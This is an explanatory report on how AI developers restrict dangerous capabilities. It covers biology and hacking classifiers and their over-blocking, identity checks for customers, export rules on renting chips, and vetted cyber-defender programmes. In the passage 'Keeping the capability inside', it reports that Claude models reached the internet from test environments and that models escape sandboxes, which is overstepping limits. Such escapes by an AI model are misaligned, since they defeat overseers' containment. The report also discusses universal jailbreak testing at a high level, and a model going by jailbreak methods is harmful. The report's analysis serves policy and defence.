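Fable 5's restrictions affected biologists most. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but before launching Fable 5 it decided that this might no longer be enough. One reason was a test in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the protein shell of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

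Fable 5 therefore went on sale with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about everyday health. Anthropic defends this decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology.

A precise classifier is hard to build because legitimate medical work often involves dangerous material. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can describe a weapons project in the same terms as this work.

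For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier transferred about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Patients can now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, and clinicians can get more help with their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Scientists who need those abilities have to apply to a separate programme for the Mythos version.

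A developer can cut false alarms in several ways, with different effects on safety. It can move the blocking line back, as in going from the wide to the narrow margin in the table above, and let more harmful answers through. It can improve the classifier so that harmless and harmful requests overlap less, which reduces both false alarms and missed harmful requests. Or it can decide to stop blocking some activity. The biology update mainly improved the classifier. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use questions, but did not say how many it now missed.

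Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the hacking safeguards in Fable 5.1. It attributed part of the drop to its decision to now let the model search for flaws, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Fable 5.1 still hands penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs to Anthropic's Opus models.

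### Over-blocking, narrow jailbreaks and a universal one

Anthropic chose to err on the side of over-blocking, which happens every day. People who lose an answer notice and complain, which gives the company evidence of the problem and a commercial reason to improve. But over-blocking does more than annoy people, because it affects those whose work is closest to the danger. A small hospital's security staff may need help with an intrusion just when a classifier is most likely to flag their questions. If they aren't in a vetted programme, they get the weaker model while a well-equipped attacker looks for a way around the classifier.

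Narrow jailbreaks are common, and tolerating them usually does little harm. Anthropic rates most of those that unlock some harmful behaviour as low to moderate in severity, because each gives an attacker only one piece of what an attack needs. That judgement is reasonable for a single jailbreak, but it is less reassuring if an attacker uses several for different stages of an operation, or fills the gaps with a weaker, unrestricted model. The 30-day records are the main defence against this, and they work only for traffic that the provider keeps.

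A universal jailbreak would remove the difference between the public and vetted versions. Before launch, in addition to the outside bounty programme, an external partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with attacks, both plainly worded and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, although the AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one.

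These results don't settle the matter, because the public has far more time than the testers. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If it had 200 million users and one in a million spent ten hours trying to break it, they would put in 2,000 hours, twice the bounty programme's 1,000. Some would be better motivated than a bounty hunter and would have no reason to report a success.

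For Fable 5.1, Anthropic later said it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. If severity follows the four draft criteria, a universal jailbreak could be rated below critical because it took great skill to use. So this statement doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, unlike the earlier assurance, which ruled out any known at the time.

The danger of a universal jailbreak depends on how quickly the provider notices it. Because the provider hosts the model, it can block a known technique for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Amazon's. But an attacker who keeps a technique secret may go on using the unrestricted model for weeks. The danger also depends on the weaker model that answers requests the classifiers block. When Anthropic replaces that model with a stronger one, as it did in biology when Opus 5 took over from Opus 4.8, users whose requests are blocked get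 more capable help.

### The pause on general release

In June, Anthropic's approach was to launch early with crude, wide filters and refine them afterwards, but in November it stopped doing this for new frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, proposes rules for the industry and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. One recent step was to pause general release, pushing back some launches, because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is to last until the company has improved the classifiers.

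In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. This delay concerns what the next model will be like, while the separate release pause concerns models that Anthropic could otherwise sell but whose filters it considers too weak.

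The invented table helps explain why Anthropic might change its approach. Suppose a new model makes each successful attack ten times as harmful. The wide margin still lets one harmful request through, but the expected damage is now what ten would have caused with the old model. Anthropic could widen the margin again, but each widening catches requests that are more likely to be harmless, until the public version is little use for programming or science. Then only a better classifier helps, and developing one takes time.

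There are reasons to doubt how far this restraint will go. Amodei sets the standard, and Anthropic decides when its classifiers have met it. Amodei also says the company has rivals that are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. But Anthropic gave up sales to make the decision, and it had easier options, such as launching with a wide margin as it had in June.

A company with only one version of each model would have had to withhold the model from everyone. Anthropic's wording covers only general release, so the company can still supply new models to vetted customers in the meantime. If it does, how long the public waits will depend on how quickly Anthropic can train a better classifier.

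## How providers establish who their customers are

A provider can sell a strong model to vetted customers before the public only if it can tell the two groups apart. Most online services have never had to do this. They open accounts with an email address and a payment card, neither of which shows who is using the account. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades under laws against money laundering, and AI and cloud companies have to adapt the banks' know-your-customer (KYC) procedure.

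### What a bank does

When a small trading company asks an American bank for an account, the bank first identifies the customer by recording the company's legal name, address and tax number. It then verifies those details against something the applicant did not write, such as a company register. Identification without verification proves very little, because an applicant can fill in the form for a company that doesn't exist.

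Next, the bank looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Under American rules that took effect in 2018, it must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, and one person who runs it. If two brothers own a holding company that owns the trading company, the bank needs the brothers' names. It checks all these names against lists, chiefly of people and firms under sanctions. Someone has to review the matches, many of which are false because thousands of people may share a name.

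After the account opens, the bank monitors payments for anything that does not fit the business the customer described, such as a furniture importer that receives large sums from strangers and sends them abroad the same afternoon. If the bank can't find an innocent explanation, it reports the activity to the Treasury's financial crimes office, and the law forbids it to warn the customer. Investigators can then combine reports from several banks that each saw only part of a scheme.

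### What changes for an AI service

| Step | Bank | AI or cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Legal name, address, tax number | Often an email address and a payment card; more for restricted products |
| Verify | Documents, registers, databases | Identity document, company records, proof of professional role |
| Find the beneficial owner | A legal duty for company accounts | Mostly the company's own policy, except where export rules depend on ownership |
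| Screen | Sanctions lists | The same lists, which name few of the people likely to misuse a model |
| Monitor | Payments | Prompts and answers, or the amount of computing a customer rents |
| Report | To a government office, by law | No general duty and no single office to receive reports |

An AI company can copy banks' identity paperwork almost unchanged, but monitoring customers is different. A bank can learn a lot from the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, but the evidence that someone is misusing a hosted model is in their conversations, so the provider has to store what customers write and sometimes read it. A company that rents out chips can see how many its customers use and for how long, but usually not what for, because they install their own software.

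AI developers also have no office to report suspicious customers to, so a person banned by one developer can apply to another with a clean record, much as a money launderer could if banks never reported suspicious accounts.

AI companies have begun to check customers even though no law requires it. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API. A representative submits a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In September 2025, Anthropic barred customers more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, regardless of where the customer operates. OpenAI's check establishes that a real person is behind an account, but an identity document doesn't show who owns the customer,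 which is what Anthropic's rule concerns. Both companies ask for more from applicants to their programmes for network defenders, considering their professional reason for access as well as their identity.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American sellers of "infrastructure as a service" to identify their customers. These companies rent out processors, storage and networks on which customers run software they choose. The department wanted to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, and to learn when foreigners trained powerful models on them.

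Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme. It would first find out whether the customer and every beneficial owner were "U.S. persons". If they all were, the provider had nothing more to do. If the customer was foreign, the provider would collect names, addresses, means of payment (including any cryptocurrency wallet), an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account, with the date and time of each use. It would verify identity through documents or other means before opening the account.

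The programme also had to cover cases where the provider could not form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It had to set out when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted use under closer monitoring, when to close the account, and what redress the customer had. The provider would keep its records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, compared with five years for American banks.

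The proposal made American providers responsible for ensuring that their foreign resellers ran equivalent programmes, because a cloud company that sells capacity wholesale knows only the reseller. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the other main duties. Providers would certify their compliance every year and would have 15 days to report any transaction they knew of in which a foreign person could train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The Commerce Secretary would define such models by technical criteria, and could restrict or ban accounts for a particular foreign person or for a foreign country with a pattern of abuse. A company with an approved programme for deterring abuse could be exempt from the identification duty. The department expected to affect about 25 core providers directly,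 but its upper estimate included almost 2,000 firms that resell services.

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal but argued that several deficiencies would make the measures ineffective. Under the text of the measures, a customer who passed as American was exempt from the rest of the scheme, so a stolen American identity was more useful to an attacker than any forged foreign one. Providers did have to use reasonable diligence on people who claimed to be American, but a good stolen identity would pass that check.

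The department had not finalised the proposal by March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. The training reports came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The customer identification programme came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so a future administration could revive it without the training reports.

### Renting a chip that a firm may not buy

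Governments care most about identifying customers when some are barred from having the product at all. From 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, with only data crossing the border.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this gap to opinions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers make with it, and that letting people use software online, without downloading it, does not export the software. These opinions made sense for office software, and they let the cloud industry grow without treating each customer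 session as a possible export. BIS was not then considering data centres whose computing power was itself the sensitive product.

By July 2026, whole businesses in Southeast Asia and the Middle East were renting advanced chips to customers in countries where the chips themselves could not lawfully go, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip released in 2022. That would raise China's supply of advanced computing by about 60%, which implies roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents without the rentals.

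Leaving the gap open has some advantages. A rented chip earns money for an American supplier or its customers, and the provider can still close the renter's account. But closing it does little good once the renter has copied out a finished model, and training one may take only a few months.

Congress has tried to close the gap by widening BIS's powers. The House passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed another version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. That bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items, and the bureau would decide which items, customers and uses to cover. Its text is broad enough to cover software used online, and so perhaps AI models. The Senate's version covers only rented infrastructure. IAPS objects that a barred company could then train its model on a managed platform,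 where the cloud company runs more of the software, and recommends covering those platforms too.

A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, addresses the lack of a reporting office. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy".

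The administration acted before the Senate did, with a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It uses BIS's existing power to control the supply of chips to data centre operators, instead of licensing each rental. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

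TPP is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to about 760 H100s, which is small for a modern data centre. Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese customer that wanted 670,000 H100-equivalents without crossing the threshold would have to spread them over almost 900 unconnected sites, where they would be useless for training one large model. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre can't install its chips for Brazilian customers and then switch to Chinese ones. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

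The rule depends on what the supplier "knows", but ignorance is mostly not a defence. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty on that basis. Official guidance treats it as a red flag if a customer won't disclose where its ultimate parent is headquartered, or if a cloud company can't confirm that its own users are not headquartered in China. A signed statement from the customer does not cancel a red flag. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the new rule's requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership. Licence conditions for some chip sales to China, published in January (Federal Register, 2026),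 also require the recipient to use KYC checks against unauthorised remote users.

The rule does not make the bills redundant, because it covers little besides chips and the next administration can rewrite a regulation more easily than a statute. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cited a Politico report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed including several bills against chip sales to China in the year-end defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act, which concerns renting chips, had gone to the same committee.

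### Why nationality is harder to establish than identity

A provider can confirm someone's identity fairly quickly by comparing their face with a passport. Export rules often depend on other facts, which vary from rule to rule. For example, a customer might be an engineer who was born in China and is still a Chinese citizen, but who later became a permanent resident of Canada. She might now work in Boston on a temporary visa for a company whose headquarters and parent are in Singapore.

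| Rule | What it asks | How it classes her |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud proposal | Is she a US citizen, a permanent resident or someone located in the United States? | A US person |
| Deemed-export rule | What is her most recent citizenship or permanent residence? | Canadian |
| June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Is she a foreign national, inside or outside the country? | Foreign |
| November 2026 chip rule | Where are the headquarters of the company and its ultimate parent? | Her own nationality is irrelevant; the company counts as Singaporean |

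Her Chinese passport would establish only her nationality, which is what the June order requires a provider to know. It doesn't record her Canadian residence or show where she is today. A person with two passports can present the more convenient one, and there is no worldwide register where a provider could look up the other. An internet address shows only where a connection seems to come from, and a cheap relay service can change that. Even checking nationality, which is simpler, takes a document that ordinary accounts don't require, and Anthropic could not readily cut off only foreigners.

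Companies are even harder to identify. Their place of registration is public in many countries, but the location of their headquarters can be disputed, and a sale of shares can change their parent company overnight. This is why the 2024 proposal would have made providers recheck their customers periodically and require customers to notify them of new beneficial owners.

### Two calculations about screening

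The numbers in both examples are invented. In the first, 1,000,000 people apply for a restricted model, and 100 of them are malicious. The provider's check stops 99% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest.

| | Applicants | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 979,902 | 19,998 |

The provider refuses 202 honest people for every attacker it keeps out. It could let refused applicants appeal to a human reviewer. If the reviewer reinstated 95% of the honest applicants but also 10% of the malicious ones, honest refusals would fall to about 1,000, while the number of attackers with access would rise from one to about eleven. Whether appeals are worth allowing depends on what one attacker could do with the model.

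The 99% figure also overstates how well the check works, because it describes a single attempt. If a refused attacker can return under a new name, with the same 1% chance each time, the chance of getting in is 18% after 20 attempts and 63% after 100. If all 100 attackers tried 20 times, about 18 would succeed. A limit on reusing one identity document, like OpenAI's, helps because each new attempt then requires a new document.

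In the second example, a provider has approved 7,500 users, all of them honest. Each has a 0.05% chance per year of being compromised: someone steals the user's password, takes over the computer or offers a bribe that the user accepts. The chance that every user gets through the year safely is 0.9995 multiplied by itself 7,500 times, or about 2%. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore about 98%, and the provider should expect between three and four. (This assumes that compromises are independent. If one breach exposes many accounts at once, quiet years become more common and bad years become worse.)

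Better identity checks at sign-up would not change this result, because nobody lied when signing up. To get the chance of any compromise down to 10%, the provider would have to cut the programme to about 210 users or make each account about 36 times less likely to be compromised. The provider can do much more to limit how long an intruder keeps access. Cutting the time it takes to notice each compromise from 30 days to one would reduce intruders' total access from about 112 days a year to less than four.

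So providers need to monitor customers as well as verify them, and verification makes the monitoring work better. A bank, similarly, has to know that a customer imports furniture before it can recognize a payment as odd. If a hospital's security team has an approved account and the account starts probing a power company's network at three in the morning, the requests themselves may look like ordinary defensive work, and only a provider that knows the customer is a hospital can tell that something is wrong.

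### Evading the checks, and what they cost

Evasion through resellers has done the most visible damage. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Investigators also suspect the company of diverting chips to China. Singapore's government has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there.

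Megaspeed came under suspicion fairly early, but the government was slow to act, so the case is more than a supplier's failure to know its customer. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. More than a year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a quarrel with China.

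Owners can use a shell company to avoid being identified by keeping each stake below the reporting threshold. If the threshold is 25%, five partners with 20% each all fall below it. The 2024 proposal also counted anyone with substantial control as a beneficial owner, but a hired director can hold the title while someone else makes the decisions. The November rule requires tracing a company to its ultimate parent, which is harder to defeat by splitting shares but depends on corporate records that some countries keep secret.

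Identity checks turn up nothing false when an account is borrowed, because the documents are real, the company exists and the approved employee has lent or sold the login. Rivals who want to copy a model through its answers can use other people's identities in a similar way. Only monitoring has much chance of catching this, which is why the second calculation matters more than the first for a small, carefully chosen programme.

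The checks also create risks for people who do nothing wrong. The records that the 2024 proposal demanded, including payment details and the time and place of each login, would reveal a good deal about a customer's life. If a provider collected them for a programme of network defenders, a foreign intelligence service could use them as a list of targets. The proposal called for encryption and limits on who could see the records, but any records a provider collects could still leak.

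Wrong refusals are also unlikely to affect all applicants equally. People with uncommon documents, common names or no fixed address fail identity checks more often than salaried employees of large American companies, and a refusal harms them more if every major provider uses the same checking service. The proposal's requirement that providers plan for redress is one of its better ideas, and AI companies could adopt it without waiting for a law.

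Identity checks can also drive customers away. Morgan Lewis remarks that data centres "are not the police, nor are they even financial institutions", and every question they ask gives a customer a reason to go elsewhere. The chip rule limits this problem because it applies to advanced American chips in data centres worldwide, whoever owns the building. No equivalent rule covers models. A developer that demanded a passport for an ordinary chatbot would lose honest customers to competitors that didn't, while an attacker could download an open-weight model without an account. Intrusive checks therefore add the most safety when customers can't get an equivalent product without them, as with a frontier model that has its hacking safeguards removed.

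## Access programmes for vetted cyber defenders

Defenders of computer networks accept stricter checks than most customers because they want models with the hacking safeguards switched off. Developers justify supplying such models by arguing that once one company has a model that finds unknown software flaws, others will have similar models within months, and attackers will get hold of some of them. Defenders who get the first model early can repair flaws before attackers find them.

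Policy researchers call this differential access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy paper, argues that withholding a capability from everyone is dangerous too. Attackers may still steal a model, build their own or use an open-weight one slightly behind the frontier. They would then face defenders who had never worked with anything like it, which the paper calls an "offensive overhang".

The argument for early access depends on defenders getting the model before attackers have a comparable one, fixes being installed in the meantime, and nobody taking the model or the list of unrepaired flaws out of the programme. Suppose a model finds a flaw in hospital scheduling software on 1 April, and attackers get a comparable model on 1 October. In those six months, the software's vendor has to confirm the flaw and write a fix, and the hospital has to install it. A fix that spreads slowly can make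 things worse, because it shows attackers where the flaw was while some users are still exposed.

### Whom to serve first

*Asymmetry by Design* offers developers three approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous. The last column of the table below matches each approach with a programme from 2026.

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the capability | Closest programme |
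|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk abilities, or ones that open models already match | Anyone, with subsidies or training for important defenders | Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner built on its public models |
| Manage Access | Medium and higher risk | Vetted groups, with identity checks and finer controls on what each may do | OpenAI's Daybreak |
| Deny by Default | The highest risk, such as giving a criminal gang the abilities of a state | A select few, under continuous monitoring | Project Glasswing at its launch |

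A developer would place a model by rating it on a scale based on one from the UK's AI Security Institute. The scale runs from 0 (no hacking skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's highest rating in any area applies overall, so a model rated 2 at one kind of hacking and 5 at another should count as a 5.

The developer then ranks defenders by how much depends on them and how well they can use and protect the tool. Makers of operating systems and large security vendors rank high on both. Many power and water operators are just as important but have few security staff, and independent researchers are skilled but less critical. The paper proposes serving the first two groups before the researchers. It also strongly recommends that nobody get advanced capabilities without meeting a minimum security standard, which many small operators would fail.

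### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with its Mythos Preview model, which it did not offer to the public. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts twelve major technology companies among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations access to the model.

Partners may use the model for defensive work. At first they mainly scanned their own code with it, but by June many were also using it to write patches and check new software before release. One partner, a bank, used it to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Mythos 5, without the hacking classifiers, followed in June.

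Partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme, which helped with secrecy but hurt everyone else who ran the same software. In May Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under the usual rules of responsible disclosure (Quartz, 2026).

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO was among those with access.

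Until October, Anthropic ran a separate Cyber Verification Program that loosened the safeguards on its public models for security professionals. It then rebuilt the programme with three levels of access. Anthropic says that every level includes Mythos 5.1 and that security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Teams that Anthropic had not picked for Glasswing could now ask for a Mythos model.

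### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started with individual accounts. It described its first scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a framework based on identity and trust. Verified users got fewer refusals on approved tasks, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive on security work. SecurityBrief UK reported that individuals using the most permissive models had to switch on Advanced Account Security, while organisations could instead attest that their staff used phishing-resistant login.

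In August OpenAI reorganised access into the Blue and Red tiers of Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations among the controls. From 1 September, every individual account also needed a hardware security key, a physical device required along with the password to log in.

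The tiers differ more than their names suggest. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

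Blue removes the classifiers, which helps people such as malware analysts, whose ordinary work sets off false alarms, but the model itself still refuses advanced work. Red customers get a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

Blue approval has also become less useful as new models have come out. In August it loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, then among OpenAI's strongest general models. Blue approval alone doesn't loosen the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so independent researchers, who can't apply for Red, have less privileged access to OpenAI's best model than they did in August.

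The top tier is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November to a select group of Red customers. An organisation gets access only after OpenAI approves it for that model and verifies its security setup, and API requests must come from approved internet addresses. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small first group to concern that the model could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI plans to extend access to every Red customer.

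### Astra's few days' head start

OpenAI also used Daybreak to stagger the release of a general-purpose model. On 3 September it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and promised it to ChatGPT's paying customers and API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the aim was to let businesses address vulnerabilities first.

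A company with a few days of early access could start scanning for flaws, but most of its fixes would come after the public had the model. By Anthropic's count, a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks on average to patch, and the software industry normally allows 90 days for a fix before anyone publishes the flaw.

The difference in safeguards lasted longer and probably had more effect. Approved Daybreak customers got a version for common defensive tasks (Fortune, 2026), and only certain partners got more. OpenAI also created a tier below the public's by training Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

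### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

The programmes succeed at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model.

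Fixing flaws goes well when the organisation that finds them owns the code. Mozilla could repair Firefox itself. Companies using Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. These are among the best defensive results on record, and only Mozilla's depended on restricted access.

Open-source software is harder, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. The Cloud Security Alliance summarised the count for May. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked it since in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

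| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | Marked fixed | Fixed, as a share of all found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,499 | 97 | 0.4% |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 4,866 | 217 | 0.6% |

Between September and November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. At that rate of fixes, maintainers would need almost 49 years to clear the 4,866 reports they already have.

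That figure is too pessimistic because the count misses many fixes. It can't include partners' fixes to their own products, since Mozilla's 271 alone exceed the total. Maintainers also patch some flaws without announcing them. Garrity has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as Anthropic's own count marks as fixed. That is 63 a month, and even at that rate maintainers would need more than six years to clear the backlog. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months.

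The bottleneck is the time people have to review and fix flaws. Anthropic had found about 29,000 possible flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers are also short of time, and some had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down its reports.

Anthropic responded with the free OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which moves the backlog of unchecked reports to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to decide on nine. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings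 prove genuine, compared with 24% of the 25 decided reports for curl. One project is a small sample, but its maintainer did the checking and had no stake in a high score.

OpenAI gets more accepted fixes per finding than Anthropic, though on a smaller scale. Across 41 open-source projects, OpenAI counts 858 findings and 263 patches, 143 of which maintainers accepted, or one accepted fix for every six findings. Anthropic's count works out to one for every 175. The most likely reason is that OpenAI develops and tests a patch before the maintainer reviews it. The next programme should do the same, even if it means scanning fewer projects.

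Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low number could equally mean that the programme worked because maintainers fixed the dangerous flaws first. Deciding between these explanations would require the exploitation rate for similar flaws found by other means.

Early access may also never let defenders finish fixing a product's flaws. Months after Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more unknown flaws in the browser that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Some may be in code written since, but others were probably already there and the earlier model could not find them. If so, each stronger model can expose flaws that earlier ones could not, and defenders need early access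 every time.

The same model also makes slow patching more dangerous. It built working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166. An attacker with such a model would only need to read about published flaws and look for machines whose owners hadn't installed the fix.

### Keeping the capability inside

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The previous section's calculation of three or four compromised accounts a year among 7,500 honest users applies to programmes of about this size. The most restricted models go to far fewer people, which makes a breach less likely and easier to spot.

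A model can also reach systems it shouldn't without anyone stealing it. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems, according to Anthropic's *Security* page. These cases happened during the company's own evaluations and didn't involve a vetted customer abusing access. But such customers run similar models with fewer safeguards, often with permission to attack systems. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6-Cyber played no part in a separate incident in which attacks reached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

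Both companies have since worked on this weakness. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, in controlled tests, Anthropic's November model, Mythos 5.2, escapes less often from sandboxes, the sealed environments for running untrusted software. OpenAI also advises Daybreak customers to keep such work away from the open internet and regularly test their sandboxes' boundaries.

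The flaws found through Glasswing need protecting as much as the models do. Volunteers, who don't have to meet Glasswing's security requirements, now have thousands of reported but unrepaired flaws in their inboxes. Anyone who broke into enough of those accounts would get much of what the programme is meant to keep from attackers.

Other people may also find the same flaws independently. Anthropic's count of duplicates was two in September and 1,670 in November. Garrity sees this as a sign that others find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, though some duplicates may be two reports of one flaw from Anthropic's own scans. If Garrity is even partly right, unrepaired flaws are staying secret for only months, from attackers as well as researchers.

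### Hospitals and water utilities

Glasswing usually measures a target's importance by whether its failure would affect 100 million people, which excludes a 40-bed hospital. *Asymmetry by Design* borrows the phrase "target-rich, cyber-poor" for such organisations, including healthcare providers, water utilities and schools, which are valuable to attackers but can barely afford basic security.

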